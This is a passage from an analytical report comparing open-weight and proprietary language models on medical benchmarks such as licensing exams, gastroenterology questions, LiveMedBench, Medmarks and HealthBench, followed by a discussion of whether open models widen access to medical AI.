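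The other *Nature Medicine* paper, *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks* (Tordjman, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested R1 against a stronger model than the first paper did, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model from December 2024. It also included Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered questions from the US medical licensing exam and worked through diagnostic and management cases from the *New England Journal* and Médicilline collections. For radiology, they applied RECIST, a set of rules for deciding whether tumours have shrunk, stayed stable or grown, and summarised imaging reports.

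| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing questions, accuracy | 0.92 | 0.95 | .04 |
| *New England Journal* cases, accuracy | 0.57 | 0.55 | .76 |
| Médicilline cases, accuracy | 0.74 | 0.76 | .06 |
| RECIST classification, accuracy | 0.74 | 0.81 | .10 |
| Reasoning steps, average rating | 3.61 | 3.22 | .005 |
| Imaging summaries, rating out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | < .001 |

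Llama scored 0.83 on the licensing questions, well behind both reasoning models, and 3.13 for its reasoning steps.

Larger gaps between the models did not always have smaller P values. Tordjman and colleagues call R1 "slightly inferior" on the licensing questions, where it trailed by 3 points, but say it performed "similarly" on RECIST, where it trailed by 7. The RECIST gap would worry an oncologist more, since a wrong classification can mean stopping a drug that works or continuing one that does not. That gap was not statistically significant (P = .10), though it might have been with a larger set of scans. The 2-point gap on the Médicilline cases came closer to significance. On the licensing questions, R1 got 8% wrong and o1 got 5%, so R1 made 1.6 times as many mistakes.

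R1's best result in the paper is its lead on reasoning steps, which would matter to a clinician who wants to check how a model reached its answer. The lead may partly reflect what the two products display, since R1 shows its full reasoning and OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. Physicians may have marked the summaries down for the steps they left out.

Some other comparisons also found R1 about level with o1. In *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, clinical experts rated the accuracy of R1's decisions at 4.19 on average and o1's at 4.15, with intervals of about ±0.16. GPT-4o got 3.76, and Llama 3 70B scored significantly lower still. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, R1 was the best of ten models at turning the written findings of brain MRI scans into a diagnosis, and radiologists, especially junior ones, interpreted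 the findings better and faster when they saw its answers and reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, put R1 ahead of OpenAI's models on the licensing exam, with 92.5%. Tordjman's group reported almost exactly the same score for R1 but ranked it behind o1, so the two papers differ mainly in what they compared R1 with.

### A comparison that does not fit

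Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, also used the *New England Journal* series and compared R1 with the same old GPT-4 results used in the Llama comparison. R1 ranked the right diagnosis first in 35% of 100 cases published between August 2022 and January 2025, against 39% for GPT-4 on its 70 cases (P = .634), and this is the basis for "comparable" in the title. But R1 listed the right diagnosis at all in only 48% of cases, against 64% for GPT-4 (P = .036), even though its lists were longer, averaging 11.9 diagnoses against 9.0.

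On the first measure, the unpaired interval for R1 runs from about 18 points worse than GPT-4 to 11 points better, which is too wide to show that the models are comparable. On the second, R1 was 16 points worse, with an interval from 1 to 31. Because the two models answered different cases, the comparisons cannot be paired, and differences in case difficulty directly affect the results.

The rankings of R1, o1 and GPT-4 in these studies cannot all hold for the same cases and scoring method. Tordjman's group found R1 level with o1. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, is clearly better than GPT-4 (evidence below), but GPT-4 is better than R1, at least at including the correct diagnosis in its list. R1's score on *New England Journal* cases was 35%, 48% or 57%, depending on who chose the cases and what counted as a correct answer. That spread is wider than most of the gaps these papers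 measured between open-weight and proprietary models.

*Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a scoping review, found 283 head-to-head comparisons between DeepSeek and other language models. DeepSeek did better in 44.5% of them and worse in 25.8%, and the rest showed no clear winner. The reviewers rated two thirds of the evidence as low quality and only 6.8% as high. DeepSeek's win rate also depends on which models it was compared with.

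### Gastroenterology questions

In gastroenterology the open-weight models did much worse. Al Shabeeb, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking proprietary and open-source language and vision-language models for gastroenterology clinical reasoning*, tested many models on multiple-choice questions in the style of the specialist board exam. The best proprietary model, o1-preview, answered 82.0% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 74.0%. The best open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered 65.7% and 61.0%.

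*Vision-Language and Large Language Model Performance in Gastroenterology* (Safavi-Naini, Ali and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, describes a test of 300 questions, 138 of which include an image. With that many questions, the unpaired margin of error is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the final version's 16.3-point gap. In August 2024 the gap was ten points, with the best proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 74.0% and the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, at 64%. By the final version, a reasoning model had raised the top proprietary score by eight points, while the top open-weight score had risen by less than two.

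Neither version included a DeepSeek model, and R1 would very likely have narrowed the gap. The closest evidence is *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, which used 203 questions from commercial preparation banks for the European exam. The open-weight models R1 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 79.0% and 77.2%, behind the proprietary o1 (84.0%) and GPT-4o (81.7%) but well ahead of Google's proprietary Gemini 1.5 Pro (68.5%).

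The intervals in that paper are too narrow, though. The interval for o1 is 81.8 to 86.3, about the width that 1,000 independent answers would give. The researchers put the same 203 questions to each model five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times to at least 94.6% of them, so the repeats add almost no information about how a model would do on other questions. Based on 203 questions, the interval for o1 would be about 5 points either side, and a 5-point gap between o1 and R1 could be chance.

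On the American questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 64% and GPT-4o scored 73.7%, a gap of about 10 points. On the European questions they scored 77.2% and 81.7%, a gap of 4.5 points. The American College of Gastroenterology restricts access to its questions, whereas the European ones came from products on general sale. Some of the models may have been trained on material close to the European questions, but that set may also just be easier. Nearly half of the American questions included an image. Giving the models the image did not improve their results on those questions, but they did about 10% better when a person described it in words.

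The small models did worst. The best quantised models that could run on a single modest machine were Llama 3.2 11B, which scored 51.7%, and Phi-3 14B, which scored 48.7%. Both were about 30 points below o1-preview. They did about as well as the same models at full precision, so compression does not explain the gap.

### Whether the models had seen the cases

Published cases can leak into training data, as exam questions do, so a model may recall a diagnosis instead of working it out. This can skew a comparison if one model had more opportunity to memorise the cases than the other, as Llama did in the Llama study. All 70 cases date from 2021 and 2022, before Llama's training text ended. Most were probably new to GPT-4, because OpenAI gave September 2021 as the point where most of GPT-4's original training data ended.

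The 22 newer cases were included to check for memorisation. Llama got 73% of them right, slightly more than its 70% on the older ones, which is evidence against large-scale memorisation. But with 22 cases, the margin of error is about 19 points either side, so the comparison could easily have missed a real ten-point advantage on the older cases.

Similar checks on other models give similar results. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, split 143 cases from the same series at the date when o1-preview's training data ended. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones (P = .59). Those percentages imply that only 34 cases came after the cut-off, so the 6-point drop is compatible with no memorisation or with quite a lot. Nori, Daswani and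 colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases, most of them published after the models' training data ended, and found that the AI systems tended to do better on these than on the full set. The group that built the set of 377 cases also found similar performance on newer cases.

Each of these checks is weak, but they mostly agree, and memorisation probably explains little of the large proprietary models' scores. The evidence is thinner for DeepSeek. Chan and colleagues conclude that R1 could not have cheated because it "claims" its training data go up to July 2024 and contain nothing from subscription journals. But a model's account of its own training is not reliable evidence, and paywalled cases can still appear in summaries and teaching material elsewhere. If R1 had memorised the cases, however, a score of 48% would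 be surprisingly low.

### The proprietary models that were missing

Buckley's group tested Llama 17 months after GPT-4 came out. In the terms of the previous section, the result shows a time lag of nearly a year and a half at GPT-4's level on this test. By the time the paper came out, on 14 March 2025, OpenAI had released several stronger models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. The other papers had the same problem to different degrees:

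| Study | Publication | Proprietary models tested | Stronger ones already released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buckley and colleagues | 14 March 2025 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024), o1-preview (September 2024), o1 (December 2024) |
| Sandmann and colleagues | 23 April 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1, o3 (16 April 2025) |
| Tordjman and colleagues | August 2025 issue | o1 | o3, GPT-5 (7 August 2025) |
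| Al Shabeeb and colleagues | November 2025 | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | o3, GPT-5 |

Peer review takes months, so researchers can hardly test models released just before their paper comes out. This delay affects open-weight models too, which is why the gastroenterology study does not include R1. The delay does not explain the comparison with GPT-4, which was no longer the best proprietary model when the researchers ran Llama. GPT-4o had been available for about three months by then.

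The Llama study did not include o1-preview, which had been out for six months when the claim of parity was published. Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview on the same 70 cases, and its list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of them, against 72.9% for GPT-4 (P = .015). This standard is looser than the one behind Llama's 70%, on which GPT-4 scores 64%, so the figures for Llama and o1-preview are not directly comparable. Still, o1-preview led GPT-4 by almost 16 points and Llama led it by about 6, which suggests that the omission mattered.

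Brodeur's group also tested o1 on the unedited records of 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when doctors know least, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians. Overall, o1 also did better than GPT-4o. The physicians who graded the answers could seldom tell which came from a model, so the grading was less open to bias than in the Llama study.

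GPT-4o, one of the two proprietary models in Sandmann's comparison, was far from the best model by then. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned *New England Journal* cases into a dialogue in which the model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, has to ask for each finding and test, and commits to one diagnosis. GPT-4o got 49.3% right and o3 got 78.6%, the highest of fifteen off-the-shelf models, which included the open-weight R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. An open-weight model that matched GPT-4o in April 2025 could therefore still have been almost 30 points behind o3 on a test like this. Nori's group also had one model play a panel of five doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge them and veto unnecessary tests. This raised accuracy by 11 points on average across models from several companies, and weaker models gained the most, so the software around a model can close some of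 the gap.

Medical papers still compare open-weight models with old or light proprietary ones, which is part of the growing delay that Gringras and Salahshoor measured. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, from September 2026, covers 189 cases with 473 questions in total. R1 got every question right in 79.9% of the cases, Qwen 2.5 32B in 76.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 71.4% and GPT-4o in 65.6%. Qwen's lead over GPT-4o is statistically significant (P = .03), and a model of its size can run on a single large GPU, which is useful for a clinic that was content with GPT-4o in 2024. But GPT-4o was more than two years old when the paper came out, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is weak evidence about the gap to the best proprietary models of 2026.

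## The gap across model generations

The evidence on whether open-weight models are catching up comes from separate projects. Each compared open-weight and proprietary models under one protocol, but the projects used different tests at different times. The best evidence would come from repeating one medical test on the leading model of each kind every few months. In the earliest useful comparison, from August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Llama 3.1 405B by ten points on the gastroenterology questions. A year later, GPT-5 led gpt-oss-120b by 9.6 points on HealthBench. Independent groups have since tested later models on a much wider range of medical work.

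### LiveMedBench and the claim of narrowing

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week to avoid leaked test questions. The cases come from four online medical communities, in English and Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. To turn a discussion into a test item, a small Qwen model first separates the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. Then gpt-oss-120b checks the advice against guidelines and research papers, and any contradiction removes the whole case. The Qwen model writes a rubric from the remaining advice, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The February 2026 version has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, about six per case.

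Two physicians checked 50 of the cases and accepted 96% and 91% of the criteria. The automatic marking is less reliable. Its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, which is better than the 0.26 for a judge that gives one overall mark. gpt-oss-120b also helped to choose the cases on which Yan and colleagues later tested it. This may have raised its score slightly, since any case whose advice it judged wrong was removed.

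Yan and colleagues tested 38 models on the full set. They also ran some of them on cases from January 2026 alone, with and without a tool that looks up medical literature:

| Model | Access | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with look-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | proprietary | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | open-weight, medical | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
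| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | open-weight | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | open-weight | 15.4 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

GPT-5.2 leads the best open-weight model, Baichuan M3, by 13.6 points. Most of that gap is OpenAI's lead over all other developers, including those with proprietary models. Grok 4.1 is nearly 11 points behind GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 18.3, below three of the open-weight models in the table. Without OpenAI's proprietary models, the gap between the best proprietary and best open-weight models would be 2.7 points.

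The paper concludes that the gap between proprietary and open models "is narrowing significantly". It cites as evidence that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5 beat proprietary models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0). This shows that the two groups overlap, but that may have been just as true a year earlier, and showing that the gap is narrowing requires measuring it on at least two dates.

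A single round of tests can show the gap at two points in time if it includes older models, because a reader can order the scores by release date. When GPT-5.1 (38.5) came out in November 2025, gpt-oss-120b was the best open-weight model among those whose scores the paper quotes, and the gap was 13.5 points. After GPT-5.2 and Baichuan M3 came out around the turn of the year, the gap was 13.6 points. It did not narrow over those two months, though that is a short period.

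Older cases also seem to inflate many models' scores. When Yan and colleagues kept only the cases posted after each model's training data ended, 32 of the 38 models scored lower. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, fell the most, by 4.0 points, and all the GLM models fell markedly. GLM-4.5 was 16.8 points behind GPT-5.2 on the full set and 20.7 behind on the January cases, while Baichuan M3's gap shrank slightly, to 12.3. The average month had only about 75 cases, so a change of a point or two on the January cases means little, but leakage of cases into training data does seem to explain some of GLM's score and not much of Baichuan's.

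Looking things up helped the weaker models most, adding 6.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 4.3 for GLM-4.5, compared with 0.3 for GPT-5.2. The gap at the top stayed at 12 points, so missing knowledge is probably not the main reason for it. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the causes of each model's 100 worst answers. Between 35% and 48% of these answers failed because they neglected details about the particular patient, such as another illness or a drug the patient could not take. The leading models rarely invented facts or lacked them.

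### Medmarks

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, cover more ground, with 30 public benchmarks and 61 models. Nineteen of the benchmarks have answers that a program can check, such as exam questions and medical calculations. The others ask for free text, which LLM judges mark. Results are given as weighted average win rates, and only 12 models took the free-text part:

| Model | Access | Checkable tasks | Free-text tasks |
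| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | proprietary | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.1 | proprietary | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Grok 4 | proprietary | 0.634 | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | proprietary | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | proprietary | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| GLM 4.7 | open-weight | 0.620 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | open-weight | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3 | open-weight, medical | 0.598 | 0.568 |
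| gpt-oss-120b (high) | open-weight | 0.587 | 0.551 |

The gap in win rate between the best proprietary and best open-weight models is 0.043 on the checkable tasks and 0.071 on the free-text ones. The checkable-task gap is about a sixth of the difference between the average for proprietary models (0.645) and the average for the smallest open-weight models (0.373). The checkable and free-text gaps are not on the same scale. The free-text win rates come from comparing 12 models with one another and average exactly 0.5, whereas the checkable-task win rates come from comparing each model with a much larger and mostly weaker field. The larger free-text gap therefore does not show that open-weight models lag further on those tasks.

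On tasks with checkable answers, all five proprietary models rank above the first open-weight one, though GLM 4.7 is only 0.004 behind GPT-5.2. On free text, Baichuan M3 and gpt-oss-120b both beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which drops from first place to eighth. LiveMedBench, which also scores free text, ranks Gemini 3 Pro below the same two open-weight models. The best proprietary model and the size of its lead evidently depend on the kind of task.

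On the checkable tasks, GLM 4.7, released in December 2025, still trailed Grok 4, which xAI had released that July. A rough estimate of the lag at Grok 4's level of performance is therefore more than five months.

Three features of the set-up affect the gap. Warner and colleagues ran the open-weight models on at most eight H100 GPUs in a single machine. This excluded the largest models, so the best open-weight model overall may have done better than GLM 4.7. They also tested gpt-oss-120b at both medium and high reasoning but ran the proprietary models only at their default settings, which were medium reasoning for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and no reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference would tend to narrow the gap. Finally, they wrote a lenient marking program for the multiple-choice questions, because small and medically trained models often gave the right answer in the wrong format.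 A stricter program would have made the open-weight models look worse than they are.

The order of the answer options also affected scores. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options on M-ARC, a small reasoning test, Grok 4's score varied by 0.11 between runs and GPT-5.1's by 0.05. Grok 4's varied by 0.02 when the order stayed the same. Differences of a few hundredths between neighbouring models in the table are probably not very meaningful.

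*Medmarks* is dated 5 May 2026, but its newest proprietary model is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By late April, OpenAI was already comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Medmarks* and *LiveMedBench* therefore cover the same generation of models, from around the turn of the year, and do not show how the gap changed afterwards.

### HealthBench from March to November 2026

HealthBench results are available for open-weight and proprietary models at several dates, but they come from different groups. Wizwand's *LLM Evaluation on HealthBench (test)*, a page that collects results from papers, includes a set from March 2026 in which GPT-5 leads with 62.6 and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores 53.0. Qwen3-30B, also open-weight, scores 49.8, ahead of the proprietary GPT-4.1 (47.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (43.5). Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from July 2024,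 scores below 33.9. Under this one protocol, open-weight models gained at least 19 points in about a year and a half.

The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is 9.6 points, coincidentally the same as in August 2025. The gap between proprietary and open-weight models may have been larger at the time, because GPT-5 was already seven months old and the list includes none of its successors. GPT-5's score is also 4.6 points lower than the one OpenAI published, so figures from different groups are not exactly comparable.

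Wizwand also reports a second score for the same test, Qworld. GPT-5 scores 35.4 and Qwen3-30B 34.9, a gap of 0.5 points, compared with 12.8 under HealthBench's own rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks third among the companies with 31.8. Changing the scoring method therefore changes both the size of the gap and which open-weight model ranks highest.

Scores that developers publish for their own models are harder to use. LLM Stats, another collection, ranks five models on HealthBench, all by scores their developers reported. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, leads with 58.0 because GPT-5 is not on the list. That is 0.4 more than OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b, and each developer chooses its own reasoning setting and answer length, which can easily move a score by more than that.

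The newest results come from independent runs by Artificial Analysis, listed in November 2026 by BenchLM, a site that compiles test results. On HealthBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 62.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.9, a gap of 1.2 points. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67.7 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 53.2, a gap of 14.5 points. The open-weight model missed 3% more points than the proprietary one on HealthBench and 45% more on HealthBench Professional.

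Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nearly identical set-ups for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. In both, the model receives a conversation with no system prompt (hidden instructions from the operator) and no tools, and writes one reply. The headline score includes OpenAI's adjustment for length. But GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench while GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional, and each model answers the 5,000 HealthBench conversations once and the 525 professional ones four times.

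### Why the two tests disagree

The 1.2-point lead on HealthBench could be due to chance, but the 14.5-point lead on HealthBench Professional is too large for that. If a model's scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of about 35 points and the answers are independent, the 95% margin for the difference between two models is about 1.4 points on HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and 4.2 on HealthBench Professional's 525. The four repeats do little to narrow the second margin.

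Answer length explains little of the 13.3-point difference between the gaps on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. If the proprietary model wrote longer answers, every 500 extra characters would, at OpenAI's length-adjustment rates, cut its lead by 1.52 points more on HealthBench than on HealthBench Professional. If its real advantage were the same on both tests, its answers would have to be about 4,400 characters longer than the open-weight model's to produce the difference. That is more than twice the 2,000-character length at which an answer receives no adjustment. Artificial Analysis also publishes the unadjusted scores and average lengths, so anyone can check this for a particular pair of models.

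Benchmark difficulty explains more. The best HealthBench score has hardly risen since GPT-5 scored 67.2, without length adjustment, in August 2025, even though models have improved a great deal. The best scores on HealthBench Professional have risen much more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5 scored 46.2, GPT-5.4 48.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 47.0 in OpenAI's first results in April 2026. Seven months later, Fable 5.2 scored almost 20 points above GPT-5.4. HealthBench therefore seems to be near its ceiling, as the InclusionMed team's trial had suggested, and a small gap on it is weak evidence of equal ability.

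The leading proprietary model on HealthBench is Sonnet 5.5, which is not Anthropic's strongest model. On Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, Sonnet 5.5 scores 54 and the larger Opus 5.5 scores 58. The index combines medical knowledge, work with long patient records, multi-step office tasks and a measure of invented facts, and it uses neither of the HealthBench tests.

Sceptics of open-weight models usually offer the explanation that developers train towards a public test. HealthBench's conversations, criteria and points have been public since May 2025, and a developer can train on a rubric by rewarding the model for each criterion it meets. Warner and colleagues show that this is easy to do. Eight of their benchmarks come with separate training questions, packaged so that developers can train on them directly, and the team trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the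 questions for three of the eight, including one benchmark that an LLM judge marks. A developer could do the same with questions written in the style of HealthBench, without using the test itself.

Nothing in these results shows that DeepSeek trained towards HealthBench, and proprietary developers can train towards a public test just as easily. HealthBench Professional is also public, though it had been out for only seven months by November. The best indirect evidence is from LiveMedBench, where scores for Kimi K2 and the GLM models fell most on unseen cases, but scores for most of the proprietary models fell too. Training towards the test may have raised DeepSeek's HealthBench score by a few points, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the test no longer separates proprietary models from one another.

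The two tests also differ in content, since most of HealthBench resembles a member of the public asking for advice, while HealthBench Professional has only clinicians' questions. Rankings can change even between similar tests. Yan and colleagues compared four proprietary models on HealthBench and LiveMedBench, both of which grade free-text answers to medical questions against rubrics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was third on HealthBench, at 35 against 52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but first on LiveMedBench, at 17.0 against 16.1. Open-weight models may be weaker on specialist questions than on everyday ones, but comparing total scores doesn't separate this from the effect of a harder test.

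The professional test is the closer match for a clinic whose staff would be asking the questions. On that test, Kimi K3 scored 53.2, well above the 43.7 scored by physicians with unlimited time and internet access, although rubrics reward long and thorough answers. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, 10.9 points more than the same model on its own. The software around a model can therefore raise its score by about three quarters of the present gap. An open-weight model could have such software too, but someone would have to build it.

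### Open-weight models with medical training

Several developers have trained general open-weight models further on medical material. The Chinese company Baichuan built M2 on Qwen 2.5 32B and M3 on Qwen3 235B. AntAngelMed, which has 100 billion parameters, is based on Ling Flash 2.0, and Google's MedGemma models are based on Gemma 3.

Warner and colleagues compared six such models with the models they came from, on the checkable tasks:

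| Medical model | Win rate | Base model | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.376 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan M2 | 0.552 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Five of the six medical models scored higher than their base models. Baichuan M2's gain combines the effects of medical training and of reasoning before answering, which its base model does not do. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of similar size with no medical training, scored 0.559, slightly higher than M2. AntAngelMed's gain is doubtful because the paper's discussion gives the figures above, but a table in the same paper lists 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for Ling Flash 2.0. If the table is right, the medical training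 added almost nothing.

The medical models compare better on free text. Baichuan M3 scored 0.568 against its base model's 0.516, and M2 scored 0.476 against Qwen3 30B's 0.413. Warner and colleagues expect further gains from medical training of the best general models. So far, though, the gains are modest, and one generation of progress in general models often improves scores as much as medical training does.

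Yan and colleagues use LiveMedBench to argue the opposite, that general models consistently beat medical ones. This is true of GPT-5.2, but that compares a leading proprietary model with open-weight ones. Among the open-weight models, the medical Baichuan M3 is slightly ahead of the general gpt-oss-120b, and it is level with Grok 4.1 on the January cases. MedGemma 27B did very poorly on the same test, scoring 5.9, but the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 6.4.

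On LiveMedBench, Baichuan M3 was about as accurate as gpt-oss-120b, the best general open-weight model, but its answers were less complete and less well communicated. It failed 44.0% of the accuracy criteria, compared with 45.5% for gpt-oss-120b and 37.5% for GPT-5.2. It failed 64.0% of the completeness criteria, compared with 55.2% and 49.6%, and 67.0% of the communication quality criteria, compared with 57.2% and 50.4%. It also failed more of the safety criteria than gpt-oss-120b, at 48.4% compared with 45.0%.

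The results developers publish for their own medical models are usually narrower than what a clinic would want to know. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), Google's paper on MedGemma, reports that the model improves on Gemma 3 by 2.6 to 10% in answering questions about medical images, by 15.5 to 18.1% in classifying findings on chest X-rays and by 10.8% on multi-step tasks. Independent tests in Medmarks confirm that MedGemma is better than its base model on text. Neither result shows that MedGemma comes close to the leading proprietary models. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, reports that Google launched its successor, MedGemma 2, which is trained to read electronic health records and medical literature, on 3 December. MedGemma 2 is too new to be included in either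 of the independent suites.

Companies often announce a medical model but offer it only through an app or a paid interface, which causes some confusion about which of these models are open. Warner and colleagues ran AntAngelMed, Ling Flash 2.0, Baichuan M2 and M3, and the MedGemma models they tested on their own GPUs, which they could do because the weights are downloadable. Whether a hospital may use a downloaded model to treat patients depends on the model's licence.

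### The gap by date

The table gives the best open-weight model and the best proprietary model in each comparison. The dates are for the results, and in several cases the models were months older.

| Date | Test | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Gastroenterology questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 74.0 | Llama 3.1 405B, 64 | 10 | Safavi-Naini and colleagues |
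| 5 August 2025 | HealthBench | o3, 59.8 | gpt-oss-120b, 57.6 | 2.2 | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | HealthBench | GPT-5, 67.2 | gpt-oss-120b, 57.6 | 9.6 | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | LiveMedBench | GPT-5.2, 39.2 | Baichuan M3, 25.6 | 13.6 | Yan and colleagues |
| March 2026 | HealthBench | GPT-5, 62.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 53.0 | 9.6 | Wizwand |
| May 2026 | Medmarks, checkable | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.663 | GLM 4.7, 0.620 | 0.043 | Warner and colleagues |
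| May 2026 | Medmarks, free text | GPT-5.2, 0.639 | Baichuan M3, 0.568 | 0.071 | Warner and colleagues |
| November 2026 | HealthBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 62.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 60.9 | 1.2 | BenchLM |
| November 2026 | HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7 | Kimi K3, 53.2 | 14.5 | BenchLM |

HealthBench is the only benchmark that appears more than once. Its gap went from 2.2 points to 9.6 within two days, was still 9.6 in March 2026 and had shrunk to 1.2 by November. The scores did converge, but HealthBench no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. The two harder rubric-graded tests, nine months apart, both had gaps of about 14 points. Because the tests differ, these results cannot show that the gap stayed the same, nor do they show that it shrank.

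Open-weight models have improved quickly. Kimi K3's score of 53.2 in November is higher than that of any model tested without extra software in OpenAI's April chart. If that chart included the strongest proprietary models then on sale, open-weight models reached that level within about seven months of proprietary ones. The estimate is rough, since OpenAI ran the April tests and a higher reasoning setting might have lifted GPT-5.4 by several points, but it fits the lags of four to ten months that others have measured outside medicine. Because proprietary models gained almost 20 points on the same test over those seven months, a lag of that length still leaves a gap of 14.5 points.

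## The argument that open models widen access, and the case for local control

An open-weight model that trails the best proprietary one by 14 points could still be more useful to a clinic that cannot pay for the proprietary model, cannot access it or is not allowed to send patient records to its owner. The case that open models widen access to medical AI is mostly about clinics like this. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) makes this case at length, and *Large language models and global health equity* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes a more cautious version for low- and middle-income countries (LMICs).

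### The argument and its premises

Wu and colleagues organise their comparison around a "health service triangle", whose corners are accessibility, quality and cost. Which of these matters most depends on the service. In an emergency, for instance, late treatment can be fatal however good or cheap it is.

They then compare proprietary and open models on range of services, access, quality and cost. They argue that a hospital building software on a proprietary model can offer only what the vendor permits, while one that holds the weights can build what it likes. Some companies block users in certain countries or restrict their payments, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Both kinds of model learn from public medical material, so their general advice should be comparable in quality, and a hospital could make an open model better than a proprietary one at specialised cases by training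 it on local data. Vendors charge for every use of a proprietary model, while self-hosting an open model requires one large upfront expense.

The evidence for this argument is thin. Wu and colleagues drew on 31 web pages about AI models, 7 DeepSeek documents and 80 academic publications, and they summarized the quality of open models in phrases such as "variable but adaptable". They did not measure whether any clinic or patient gained access to something new. They inferred their claim about quality from how developers train models, and it fails for the strongest models, where open ones are well behind on the harder medical tests. Their best practical evidence comes from China, where hundreds of hospitals announced within a few months that they had installed DeepSeek's models locally. This shows that many hospitals will self-host when a good model is free to download, but it is much weaker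 evidence about village clinics, which have less equipment and fewer technical staff.

Chen and colleagues worry that global health disparities could worsen because developers have built and deployed language models mostly in high-income countries. They think that cheaper and open models "show promise" in spreading the benefits, but their five-part roadmap covers people, products, platforms, processes and policies, so they think low- and middle-income countries need more than better models.

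Neither paper sets the argument out step by step. For open models to leave underserved patients better off, six things have to be true:

1. Open models are good enough at the medical tasks in question.
2. They cost a clinic less to obtain and run than proprietary models.
3. The clinic can keep the model and its patients' data under its own control, and can adapt the model to local practice.
4. The models work in the languages and conditions of the patients who now lack care.
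5. The clinic can use them safely without a vendor.
6. Having them improves care.

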